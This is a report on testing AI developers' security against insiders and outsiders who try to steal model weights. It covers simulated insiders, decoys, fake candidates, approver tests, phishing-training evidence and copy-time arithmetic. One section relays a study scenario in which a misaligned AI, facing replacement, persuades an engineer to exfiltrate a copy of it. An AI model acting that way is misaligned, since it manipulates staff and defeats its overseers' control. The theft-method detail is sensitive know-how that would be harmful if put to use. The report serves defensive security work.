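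If testers use an AI agent to hold conversations with staff, a person should approve each message, and the agent should be able to reach only the accounts in the test. AISI's general security monitoring caught unusual traffic, but it had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

### Getting into the office

In an office-entry test, a tester without access rights tries to reach a place where an intruder could do harm. TIBER-EU allows this if the company formally consents, but the Iowa arrests showed that the landlord and the guards' employer may have to agree too.

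The result is easier to judge if the tester has a precise target, such as leaving a marked box in the meeting room where researchers discuss unreleased models. RAND, in its July 2026 report on algorithmic insights, describes how Australian intelligence agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor in 2004 and hid listening devices in the cabinet room. A tester could similarly arrive as a maintenance worker without a booking and see whether reception checks.

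Testing whether staff find a hidden device is separate from testing whether they stop an intruder. The OpenAI engineer charged in October 2026 allegedly hid a recording device behind a television in a conference room, and as an employee he didn't need to get past reception. A developer can have an exercise controller hide an inert device in the same way and count the days until someone reports it. If nobody does, the developer has a weakness that better locks wouldn't fix.

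Testers should carry a letter of authorisation with the phone numbers of two controllers, and show it as soon as a guard asks for proof. For each door, they should note whether a lock, a guard or an employee was supposed to stop them. An employee who holds a door open for a stranger is often being polite, so the report should identify the door but not the employee. If many people do it, a barrier that admits one person at a time may work better than reminding staff again.

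Some checks need no deception, such as the random spot checks RAND recommends for the workspaces of staff who handle sensitive research. An inspector walking through the building one evening can count unlocked screens and whiteboards that still show research notes.

### Approaches outside work, and what a conversation can leak

In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal described how OpenAI warns its staff about spies, in an article that Mint republished. In one training scenario, a stranger who keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground with a child makes small talk with an OpenAI employee, asks about work, and turns out to be a spy. People familiar with the training said it also covers outsiders who offer money, listen in on conversations in cafes or try to seduce employees. Staff learn not to wear the company's logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited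 the cleaners. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

All of this is training. The article does not show that OpenAI sent anyone to approach an employee under a false identity, or measured what employees did after a briefing. An employee may remember the playground story and still talk about work with another parent.

Intelligence officers call this kind of questioning elicitation. They steer a seemingly innocent conversation towards something they want to know. RAND added elicitation to the attack methods in its report on algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Unlike weights, some insights can be explained in a few sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even the idea behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, could have leaked in a casual chat at a party.

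RAND based its findings on the judgement of 20 experts and on published cases, so it did not measure how often researchers reveal sensitive information. The experts were most worried about human sources, including employees who unintentionally say too much. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

A conversation can only help an attacker with a later step in stealing weights, for example by revealing who approves requests. But an attacker may be able to steal an insight through conversation alone, although using it still takes computing power and skilled engineers. Testers should therefore score conversations against two lists of protected facts, one for weights and one for insights.

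Before the test, two senior researchers can independently mark sample facts as public or protected. If they often disagree, the developer has already found a problem, because employees can't be expected to protect facts that senior staff don't agree are secret. The testers should also write down everything they know or can guess before each conversation. Otherwise they may count a fact as a leak when the employee only confirmed what was already in a published paper. RAND suggests planting slightly different versions of a secret to trace leaks. Testers can adapt this by giving each participant a different harmless detail, so that the controllers can trace any detail in a tester's notes to its source.

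Having testers secretly befriend employees in their private lives would do more harm than the results could justify. A developer can instead ask for volunteers and tell them that someone will try to get protected information from them at a work event during the next two months. The volunteers will be more careful than usual, so a good result doesn't show that other staff would do as well. If many volunteers still give away protected information, the problem is probably worse among colleagues who haven't been warned.

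The tester can play an investor or a recruiter, but the recruiter role needs special care because a volunteer might be looking for another job, and the employer has no right to learn this from a security test. The tester should leave any such interest out of the notes and never make an offer that someone might act on. Testers should never use seduction or friendships that involve children, even with volunteers. Staff can instead read the playground story one meeting at a time and say when they would report the stranger. Their answers show whether they know what to report and to whom, but not whether they would actually report it.

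To test whether its briefings work, a developer could brief a randomly chosen half of the volunteers before the exercise and the rest afterwards. If the two groups reveal protected facts equally often, the briefing needs to change.

### Testing the hiring process with a fictitious candidate

North Korean IT workers have used false identities to get jobs at US companies. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired one as a software engineer. He used a stolen American identity and passed four video interviews and a background check. KnowBe4 noticed when his work laptop began loading malware, and said it cut the laptop off about 25 minutes after the first alert. An Arizona woman, who was sentenced to prison in 2025, helped such workers get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. She kept the employers' laptops in her home so that the workers appeared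 to be in the United States. The workers' main purpose was to earn money for their government, but the same method could get a spy hired by an AI developer.

To test for this, the controllers can send a fictitious candidate through the normal process. They need a skilled engineer who agrees to play the part, and at least one controller in the personnel department. The candidate's story should contain specific problems that the company's checks ought to find:

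| Stage | Problem in the candidate's story | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | A different person appears at the second interview | Nobody notices, or nobody reports it |
| References | The only contact details for a former manager come from the candidate | The recruiter does not look for an independent number |
| Laptop delivery | The candidate asks for delivery to a new address | The company sends the laptop without checking the candidate's identity again |
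| First day | The person who starts work is not the one who had the interviews | The new employee receives a login |

If a candidate fails the technical interview, the controllers can still test the later stages by placing a finished file among those of real new employees and starting a new attempt at the laptop stage, as testers do with a leg-up.

Testers shouldn't forge identity documents, which is generally a crime, or give false information to an outside background-check company without its agreement. A lawyer should also approve the invented work history. The test should stop before anyone signs a contract or a real applicant loses a place. Each test takes up several hours of interviewers' time, so one or two fake candidates a year may be enough. Testers should record which check exposed the candidate and how long it took. If an interviewer became suspicious but had nobody to tell, setting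 up a way to report doubts is more important than improving interviewers' ability to spot fake candidates.

Such a test could also make recruiters suspicious of foreign applicants. As the Journal noted, the leading AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and most applicants with an unfamiliar accent or a recent change of address are honest. The company should apply the same checks to everyone. The test should record whether recruiters completed them, so rejecting the fictitious candidate on a hunch would not count as a pass. The controllers can also measure how long the checks delayed real applicants, such as those who had just moved house.

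Even a perfect result shows only that the hiring process catches false identities. RAND warns that a capable adversary may train its own people for years and help them become strong applicants. Such a person can apply under a real name, with real qualifications and honest references, and pass every check. Security then depends on how much a new employee can access, and how soon.

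## Testing whether a malicious or recruited insider would be stopped

A developer can test whether its controls would stop an employee from stealing model weights, whether its monitoring would detect the attempt, and whether colleagues would report what they saw. No exercise can identify in advance who would betray the company. Phishing tests reveal nothing about such a person, because an employee who wants to help an attacker may report every phishing email within minutes and still copy files.

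The design of such a test should depend on how recruiters work. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report on model weights, says companies tend to imagine a stranger in a dark alley offering money for a betrayal. He says an intelligence service is more likely to tell a story that suits the employee's beliefs, for example that AI should be free for everyone, or that a journalist needs proof of what a model can do. It may start with favours that seem harmless and later threaten to expose them. Nevo also says, without giving figures, that some colleagues usually suspect an insider, so a lot depends on whether they report it.

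| Method | What to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated insider: an employee tries to take a stand-in file under agreed rules | Steps completed; time until someone notices | An honest volunteer may behave differently from a thief |
| Decoys: files or credentials that raise an alarm when someone touches them | Share that raise an alarm; time until an analyst responds | An insider who knows where the weights are can ignore them |
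| Approver test: access requests with no good reason behind them | Share refused, and share of justified requests approved | A few approvers produce few results |
| Tabletop exercise: security, HR and legal staff talk through a case | Time to each decision; decisions nobody had the authority to make | People may not do what they say they would |

### An employee who plays the insider

For a simulated insider exercise, the controllers choose a trusted employee whose role would make them worth recruiting to an attacker, such as an infrastructure engineer. They give the employee written permission to try to take a stand-in for the weights. The stand-in should be about as large as the real file and have the same access rules. The employee starts with the role's normal access, can ask for more, and keeps a timestamped log. The rules forbid touching real weights or weakening any control that protects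 them. The company also promises not to punish colleagues who help the employee by mistake.

As in other red-team exercises, the security team shouldn't know about an insider test beforehand. Nevo recommends linking testers' pay to their success, including whether they stay undetected. He has heard organisations say that their testers always get in but the defenders always notice. This is poor evidence of good detection if the testers had no reason to hide.

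Suppose a Larkfield engineer finds the stand-in file on day 1, gets into another team's storage on day 3 and requests the file on day 6. The approver refuses. The controllers then grant the approval so that the exercise can continue, and the engineer copies the file slowly until an analyst notices 12 days later. The engineer completed two steps without help, failed at the third and reached the fourth only with the controllers' help.

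Whether detection in 12 days is fast enough depends on the egress limit. If the file is two terabytes and the limit is 20 gigabytes a day, a full copy takes 100 days, and about 12% of the file has left when the analyst notices. With a limit of 200 gigabytes a day, the insider could copy the whole file in 10 days, before the analyst notices.

The exercise should also cover the period before the participant copies anything. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what personnel security can teach about AI systems that misuse their access, note that insiders typically gain more access than their role gives them. The controllers can count how many sensitive projects the participant can read about without asking anyone. A Reuters article republished by NDTV cited people familiar with OpenAI as saying that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many unrelated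 projects. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories and that its shared repository does not contain model weights.

Martin and Mercer also list characteristics that testers can use to vary the insider role, including whether the insider acts deliberately, whether an outsider directs them, how well they hide, whether they became a threat before or after joining, and how much access they have. Larkfield could run one exercise with a departing employee who hurriedly copies files, and another with a patient recruit who takes instructions from a controller.

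The participant can test whether colleagues report suspicious behaviour by doing a few things that ought to seem odd, such as asking repeatedly about a restricted project. Afterwards, the controllers must tell everyone who noticed the behaviour that it was an exercise, or the participant may remain under suspicion for years.

A volunteer acting with permission doesn't fear prison and has only weeks to prepare, while a real insider may have years. At least one employee also learns how to steal the weights during the exercise, so the controllers should keep the number of participants small, restrict access to the report and quickly fix the weaknesses it reveals.

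### Decoy files and credentials

Staff have no legitimate reason to open a decoy, so the company has reason to question anyone who does. Larkfield could plant a folder that seems to hold an unreleased model, or an API key (a code that lets a program use a service) that gives no access and alerts the security team when someone tries it.

The controllers should themselves test the decoys from ordinary accounts. Suppose they test 20 decoys, 17 raise an alarm, and analysts follow up 11 of the alarms within an hour. The alarms worked 85% of the time, but the company responded promptly to only 55% of the attempts. The lower figure is a better guide to how the company would respond to a real insider.

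Decoys work best against people who have to search for what they want, such as a contractor or a basic insider. A researcher who uses the real weights every day has no need to open a decoy folder. If nobody touches a decoy for a year, there may have been no insider, or the insider may have already known where the real weights were.

Backup software, search tools and curious employees can all set off false alarms by opening decoy files. So can AI agents, which the Reuters article notes can now sift through a large code repository. An employee might ask an AI assistant a vague question and trigger a decoy without seeing the file. The log should therefore record which program opened the file and what the employee asked for. The names of decoys also matter, because a file called "salaries 2027" would mostly catch nosy people rather than the people the developer is looking for.

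### Requests that an approver ought to refuse

Two-party control offers little protection if the second person approves everything. Controllers can test for this by sending approvers requests that have no good justification, such as one from someone who is on leave that week, or one for a full copy of the weights when the task needs only the model's answers.

As in the help-desk test, the controllers should mix these requests with genuine ones and record how approvers handle both. They should also record whether approvers report the requests they refuse, because an insider whose refused request goes unreported can ask someone else.

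Larkfield has eight approvers and planned only four test requests. Even if it sent 12 over a year and the approvers refused 11, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such requests they would approve would run from about 0.2% to 38%. The average can also hide differences between approvers. If seven refuse every unjustified request and the eighth approves them all, the average refusal rate is 88%, but an insider who knows whom to ask will succeed every time.

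The test is worth running with different requesters, because approvers may question a new engineer closely but approve the same request from a respected senior colleague, who could do more damage. With both employees' consent, the controllers can send requests in their names with the same weak justification, then ask the approvers what persuaded them.

### A tabletop exercise with HR and legal

Responding to a suspected insider takes several departments, and each has only part of the information. Suppose an engineer with access to weights resigns to join a rival. HR knows about the resignation, the security team has the download records, and a manager remembers an odd question about backups. A lawyer knows which of the engineer's messages the company may read, which could depend on whether the engineer works in San Francisco or Berlin.

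In a tabletop exercise, these people sit together while a controller gives them new facts every ten minutes. An observer records how long they take to decide whether to suspend the engineer's access, whether suspending it would warn him, and when to call the police. The exercise is often most useful for finding decisions that everyone thought someone else had the authority to make.

At least one scenario should involve an innocent employee, so that the group practises clearing people as well as catching them. Another could start with an employee admitting that she told a "journalist" a few minor details and that the journalist is now threatening to expose her. If the group's first instinct is to dismiss her, the next employee in that position has a good reason to keep quiet and do what the blackmailer wants.

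The group will probably overestimate how fast it would act. A security chief may say the company can cut off an account in five minutes, but only a test can confirm that. After the discussion, the controllers can run a live check, such as asking the night shift to suspend a volunteer's account and timing how long it takes.

### Fake bribes and recruitment offers

A developer could also send someone to offer its staff money for secrets. Some police forces, including New York's, test officers with staged opportunities for misconduct. The argument for testing AI developers' staff this way is that none of the other methods shows whether an employee would report an approach from a stranger. Such a report could expose a spy before any theft. Staff who know that an offer may be a test might also be quicker to report a real one.

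The obvious objection to such a test is entrapment. In US criminal law, defendants can use entrapment as a defence if the government induced them to commit a crime they were not already inclined to commit. This defence doesn't normally cover inducement by a private employer, but the moral problem is similar. The company could tempt an employee with large debts into a sale she might never have sought, and end her career. Colleagues who heard about it might suspect every new acquaintance of working for their employer, and might stop telling the company about money troubles it could have helped with.

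Fake offers could easily become discriminatory. According to the Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, some Trump administration officials call AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals a security vulnerability. To make a test realistic, testers might have someone posing as a Chinese recruiter approach Chinese engineers. Those engineers would then be tested more often than their colleagues, and the company would record more failures among them even if they were equally honest.

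The results would also be nearly useless as an estimate of honesty. Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 employees well enough to be 98% confident that each would not steal the weights. Even with 50 such employees, he points out, the chance that at least one would leak them is almost two-thirds. If each were 99.9% reliable, the chance would be about 5%. That is an enormous difference in safety, but a test could barely detect it:

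| Chance that each person would accept | Chance that at least one of 50 would accept | Chance that a test of all 50 finds nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 95% |

A clean result would be only about 2.6 times as likely with the far more trustworthy group. The calculation also assumes that people respond to a fake offer as they would to a real one, although a real recruiter may spend months gaining someone's trust. An employee who accepts may also be playing along to gather evidence before reporting the recruiter.

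The objections seem stronger than the case for secret offers. A developer can test its reporting system without tempting anyone. For example, a volunteer can tell the security team an invented story about a man at a conference who offered $20,000 for the names of approvers. The test's controllers then record how soon someone responds, whether the report stays confidential and whether the volunteer would be willing to report again. They can also have two volunteers of different nationalities tell the same story to different analysts. One pair would prove little, but if one analyst thanks the volunteer and the other interrogates them, the company has a problem to fix.

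### Why screening tools flag mostly innocent staff

Some companies use software to monitor employees for signs of an insider threat, such as unusual downloads or working hours. Aviv Nahum, whose company Above Security sells such a tool, told the Journal that checking someone's identity and then trusting them can miss threats that develop over time. This is a fair criticism of relying on checks at hiring, but because insiders are rare, most of the people flagged by a tool that monitors everyone may be innocent.

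Suppose three of Larkfield's 1,500 employees are malicious insiders. A very good tool flags 90% of insiders and only 1% of honest staff:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Honest staff | 15.0 | 1,482.0 | 1,497 |
| **Total** | **17.7** | **1,482.3** | **1,500** |

The chance that a flagged employee is an insider is 2.7 divided by 17.7, or about 15%. With only one insider among the 1,500, it would be about 6%. For half of the flagged employees to be insiders in the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.18%.

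Running the tool more often makes this worse. If it checks everyone monthly and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it will flag about 170 honest employees at least once in a year. Using the tool only on the 40 people with access to weights reduces the number of false alarms, but a flag is no more likely to be correct unless insiders are more common in that group.

An average false-alarm rate can also hide unfairness. Suppose one-third of the staff are foreign nationals who often travel abroad to see family, and the tool wrongly flags 2% of them but only 0.5% of everyone else. The overall rate is still about 1%, but foreign nationals receive two-thirds of the false alarms.

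The tool can still help decide which records an analyst should look at first. If a careful review then cleared 95% of the innocent people flagged and kept 90% of the insiders, about three-quarters of those still under suspicion would be insiders. This works only if the review uses different evidence from the tool. If the tool flagged someone for foreign travel, an analyst learns nothing new by confirming that the person travelled abroad. A buyer should ask a vendor how many people its tool would flag each month, how many of them would be innocent, and how the rates differ between groups.

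### Checking the plan against four cases

A stricter way to use a past theft is to ask whether any exercise in the developer's existing plan would have tested what the insider did. Naming a test that would have caught the theft is easy in hindsight. The cases below differ in how much is proven.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. The original indictment, announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, alleged that he had secretly worked for two companies based in China while employed at Google. According to the Department, Google hired him in 2019 and the later indictment dated the conduct from about May 2022, so a background check at hiring could not have found it.

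Ding took thousands of pages of documents, which are so small compared with a model's weights that a limit designed to slow the theft of terabytes would hardly affect them. A simulated insider exercise would have tested for this kind of theft only if the participant had tried to take research documents as well as the stand-in for the weights. Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while he was in China. A participant could ask a colleague to do the same and see whether the colleague reports the request.

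xAI has sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, over confidential material about its model Grok. SC Media's *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk* describes xAI's allegations that he downloaded the material and deleted logs to hide it. The allegations are not court findings, and the column includes no reply from Li.

If the claims are true, an exercise that only checked whether an analyst reads the logs could have missed the problem. The participant should also try to delete test logs, to see whether a second copy survives and whether anyone notices the gap. A tabletop exercise about a departing engineer would show whether HR tells the security team about the resignation in time for the team to review the engineer's recent downloads.

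US prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. According to the criminal complaint, OpenAI staff found a recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026 (National Herald, *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*). Investigators believe it had been there for about two days. Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings from OpenAI throughout September, many of which may involve trade secrets (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026).

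Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, quotes the defence as saying in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. The defence filed the motion before prosecutors described the audio files, and prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. A judge has since allowed his release on a $1 million bond, according to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

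The detection time in this case depends heavily on when the measurement starts. OpenAI found the device within about two days, but if the prosecutors' account is right, the recording had gone on for weeks. The complaint also alleges that Alfozan used an internal tool to look up meeting rooms and executives' whereabouts. A developer could test whether anyone notices such searches by listing a fake executive meeting in the tool, though many honest employees also look up rooms.

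Nine days passed between the discovery and the arrest. According to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, OpenAI said it coordinated his dismissal with federal investigators to avoid interfering with the case. A tabletop exercise could rehearse such a wait, in which a company has to limit a suspect's access without alerting him.

The defence has also offered innocent explanations for some of the evidence. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that investigators found several electronic devices in his home, which his lawyers said the family used to monitor heat, water and the cat's litter box. They also said he had travelled to and from Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years. A screening tool that counted foreign trips would also flag many immigrants with parents abroad.

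In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a few people working for its data-labelling suppliers had obtained an API key through a security flaw. They then used models that their jobs did not involve, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the route was open for several weeks before an outside tip arrived in April. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and said nobody had taken weights or customer data. This is Anthropic's account and does not include the contractors' side.

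In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a claim that outsiders were using Mythos Preview through a contractor's credentials. It is unclear whether this was the same incident.

Anthropic took weeks to learn of the problem and needed an outsider's help to do so, but it then responded quickly. An exercise starting from a contractor's account might have revealed the flaw, and a decoy key in the labelling system might have raised an alarm. But Anthropic said its February risk report had not considered these platforms a source of risk, so a test plan based on that report would have left them out. About 50,000 people had access through the platforms. Outside suppliers had vetted these people, many with checks Anthropic later called inadequate.

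### What vetting can add

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, argues that AI developers need better background checks. Ordinary commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. Checks for a US government security clearance also cover finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, patterns of mental health treatment and social media. They may include a polygraph, and applicants who lie can face legal consequences beyond losing the job. *AI Security Priorities* suggests giving some researchers full clearances or using parts of the clearance process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence services. Some of its authors disclose commercial interests in security testing and monitoring, but not in background checks.

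Deeper background checks might find an applicant whose debts or contacts make them easy to pressure. It is hard to estimate how many thefts these checks would prevent, because many personnel security practices have limited evidence behind them, as Martin and Mercer acknowledge. They also say that most known insiders became insiders after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Well-trained infiltrators may be harder to catch, so they may be undercounted. Still, a company that puts most of its effort into hiring checks is probably looking for the less common kind of insider.

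The agenda therefore recommends repeating checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly. A developer can use its records to test whether this happens, without deceiving anyone. If 14 people joined Larkfield's group of 40 in the past year and only nine had a new check before they received access, the policy failed for the other five.

Vetting also has drawbacks. The agenda warns that overly strict rules can slow research, put off talented applicants and make the company too dependent on a few cleared people. Employers may lack the legal right to collect some information, and the agenda recommends that governments clarify this. Questions about foreign contacts will affect immigrants most, so the company should let people challenge the result.

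### An engineer persuaded by an AI system

Some motives for stealing weights would not show up in a background check. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a fictional lead security engineer known for his high standards. Over three months, he secretly comes to rely on his company's internal AI for emotional support. When the AI expresses sadness that a newer version will replace it, he decides to save a copy for himself. He uses his privileges to bypass the controls on outgoing data, and a colleague who knows how careful he is approves the transfer. The company later finds that the model was badly misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its developers did not intend, but a copy now exists outside the company's control.

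Nothing like this is known to have happened. Levy and colleagues asked eight experts to judge five such scenarios, and the median expert rated four of them realistic or very realistic. These ratings are weak evidence of how likely the scenarios are, because they are only eight people's opinions about hypothetical events. The experts also disagreed widely about which scenarios were most dangerous, partly because they differed on how persuasive an AI system could be.

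The story is still useful for finding gaps in a test plan. Its insider runs the security systems, whereas many plans would cast an infrastructure engineer as the insider and let the security team judge the result. The controllers therefore need someone outside that team who can tell whether a control has changed. The approver tests should also include a request from the most trusted person in the company. Having an AI system secretly befriend employees to see whose resolve weakens would raise the same objections as a fake bribe. A developer could instead give staff someone to talk to in confidence if they become attached to a model.

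Levy and colleagues compare their engineer with Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for the KGB. When FBI specialists found password-cracking software on Hanssen's computer, he said he had installed it to connect a colour printer, and the security manager accepted this. An exercise could recreate this by placing a harmless imitation of a forbidden program on a respected employee's laptop, with that person's agreement. When an analyst finds the program, the employee offers a weak excuse, and the controllers record whether the analyst checks the excuse.

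## Turning test results into training and security controls

Suppose a Larkfield help-desk agent registers a new security key for a caller who failed the identity checks. The company could retrain the agent, or it could change the software so that nobody can register a key until the employee's manager confirms the request. Retraining is quicker to arrange, but the next caller may reach a different agent, or the same agent on a busy afternoon. The software change would prevent any agent from registering the key alone, even one who completely believes the caller.

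Training makes most sense when people don't know what to do, for example if nobody has told approvers to check whether a project is still open. If they know the rule and still make mistakes, or if one mistake is enough for an attacker, the developer should change the system first. The best evidence on what training can achieve comes from phishing studies at a medical centre, a Swiss company and an American university.

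### What training achieved in three large studies

In the trial at UC San Diego Health, Ho and colleagues studied five random groups of about 3,950 employees each, who received simulated phishing emails over eight months. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page, which was either plain text or an interactive exercise and gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just clicked. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error page.

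The failure rate in the training groups averaged 1.7 percentage points lower than in the group without training. After adjusting for the lure and other differences, the researchers estimated that training reduced the odds of failing by 9.5% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 14%). The effect was therefore real but small. In a mass mailing to Larkfield's 1,500 staff, a drop of 1.7 points would mean about 25 fewer clicks. The same drop would hardly protect the 40 people who can request access to weights. If each person's chance of clicking fell from 10% to 8.3%, the chance that at least one of them clicked would fall only from 98.5% to 96.9%.

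The benefit of training also depended on the lure. About 3.4% of the untrained group clicked on a warning about their login account, compared with roughly 1% of the training groups. Between 30% and 32% of every group clicked on the fake change to the vacation policy.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who were offered one but didn't finish it. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who completed the plain-text training did no better afterwards. But finishing the interactive version required answering every question, so the people who finished it may have been more diligent than those who finished the plain-text version.

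The medical centre also requires a security course every year. Employees who had taken it recently were no better at avoiding the lures than those who had taken it many months earlier. This is weaker evidence than the trial because there was no untrained group for comparison.

Lain and colleagues tested whether the content of training matters. In three tests over six weeks at the Swiss company, some randomly chosen groups saw a training page if they submitted credentials. Others received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would lead to mandatory training.

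| Response to a failure | People who failed at least once | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The warning email worked about as well as the training page, and combining them brought no significant further benefit. The researchers concluded that employees benefited from the reminder rather than the advice. In interviews, people who had failed several tests already knew the usual warning signs but had been in a hurry. However, the study did not test a reminder alone, because every reminder came with either training or a threat. The numbers are also small, since 7.9% of 127 is ten people and 0.7% of 151 is one.

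Another group received the explanation and training the next morning and did as well as people who saw the training page immediately. This result supports Larkfield's plan to show a neutral error page first.

Hydari and colleagues found that at the university, clicking a lure and then seeing the training page raised people's chance of clicking the next lure by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The increase was largest, about 11 points, when the next lure used exactly the same persuasion tactics. It was about 4 points when the two lures shared none. People who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were slightly more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. The researchers suggest that people may learn from a friendly page that clicking has no consequences.

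The design of the page seemed to matter a lot. The increase was 6.2 points after a page with none of the features studied, 1.3 points after a page that appealed to emotion or addressed the mental shortcuts behind the mistake, and close to zero if that page also urged people to report phishing. However, the university did not assign the designs at random. It used the emotional pages only with lures that aroused curiosity, and people were less likely to repeat a mistake after those lures anyway. Larkfield could test the effect of the design by showing each version of the page to a random half of the people who click.

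### Why the results conflict, and what training is still for

The hospital trial and the university study made different comparisons, so their apparently contradictory results could both be right. Ho and colleagues compared groups who would see training if they clicked with a group who would see an error page. Hydari and colleagues compared people who had clicked and seen training with people who had not clicked. A training page could help a little even if people who have clicked remain more likely to click again than people who haven't.

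Timing may explain another conflict. Lain and colleagues sent their lures a few weeks apart and found an improvement, while *Phishing in Organizations* covered 15 months and found more dangerous actions among people assigned to a training page. If training works mainly as a reminder, its effect could easily fade between widely spaced tests. Results also depend on the measure used, since the training page in the shorter study significantly reduced repeated submissions but not repeated clicks.

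Some of the most favourable results come from laboratory volunteers, who in one experiment spent 15 minutes on the training material. Others come from companies that tracked failures over time without an untrained group to compare against. Tóth and colleagues, for example, saw failures fall during a year in which everyone who failed had to take a course, so they couldn't separate the effect of the course from that of easier lures or summer holidays.

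These email studies provide little evidence about whether help-desk agents would benefit from rehearsing difficult calls, or whether approvers would benefit from practising how to check requests. Such training teaches a procedure, and a developer can test it directly.

Training may be most useful for teaching people to report suspicious emails. Hydari and colleagues estimated that people who had clicked and seen the training page were 0.8 percentage points more likely to report the next lure, a modest gain, but staff reported only 5.6% of the university's lures overall. More reports don't necessarily mean many more false alarms. In *Phishing in Organizations*, over 60% of the employees who reported anything were right at least 80% of the time. Most of those who were always wrong had reported only one email, so a company shouldn't discourage someone after one mistake.

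A short course for Larkfield could cover how to report in each channel, why to report even after clicking, and whom to phone urgently. Everyone should take it, since a training page shown only to people who fail a test misses most staff. In a typical test at UC San Diego Health, about 90% of employees didn't click and so received no training.

### Controls that make one deceived employee insufficient

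Ho and colleagues thought technical measures would probably be a better investment than training. They suggested hardware-based login and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* calls hardware-based login "two-factor authentication", which is too broad because that term also covers one-time codes. A fake page can ask for a code as well as a password and pass both to the real site within seconds.

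Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls on access to its model weights. The list gives no figures on how often the controls work, but they correspond to many of the failures that staff tests can reveal.

Hardware security keys protect an employee who tries to log in on a fake page. The browser gives the key the site's address, and the key produces a signature valid only for that address, so an attacker who collects the signature on a fake site can't use it on the real one. But keys don't stop a caller from persuading the help desk to register a new key, or an employee from approving a malicious application after a genuine login. They are also much less useful if the login system accepts a weaker method when someone loses a key.

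Anthropic also lets only approved, company-managed devices log in to systems that contain weights, so a caller who gets a new key registered still needs a company laptop. Testers should try to get one, for example by asking for a replacement to be sent to a new address. This control doesn't help if malware is running on an approved laptop or if the attacker is an employee who already has one.

Software allowlisting, which lets a laptop run only approved programs, is the main defense when an employee opens a malicious file. In 2025, Anthropic claimed only that allowlisting and its other laptop security software together block less sophisticated malware. AI researchers regularly write and run new code, so their approved programs usually need to include some that run scripts. An attacker can send a script for one of these programs instead of a new program.

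After someone logs in, the system typically issues a temporary token so they don't have to log in again for every action. An attacker who copies the token doesn't need the security key. Two of Anthropic's controls address this. Cloud accounts with special privileges have to log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, even if the token is valid. An exercise where the controllers give the tester a copied token would check both controls. Neither stops malware on an employee's own laptop, which may already be on an approved network and can wait for the next login.

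Two-party control is meant to stop an attacker who has taken over one account. It depends on the second person checking each request, but people get careless when almost every request is harmless. Anthropic noticed this among staff who review commands before its coding assistant runs them. A command seemed to get past them if it merely looked relevant to the task. Regular tests can counter this by sending approvers requests they should reject.

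Several of these controls may depend on the same few administrators. An engineer who runs the login system might be able to register a key, approve a device and extend the list of trusted networks. Against that engineer, the three controls together offer little more protection than one. Anthropic's protections still do not cover sophisticated insiders, because defending against them would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

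### How long it takes to copy two terabytes

An egress limit can help even after every earlier control has failed. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so the time to copy a model of that size is:

- at 1 gigabit per second: 16 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours
- at 10 megabits per second: 16 trillion ÷ 10 million = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days

| Limit | Full copy | Share copied in one hour | Time until 1% has left |
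|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 22.5% | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 2.3% | 27 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 0.2% | 4.4 hours |

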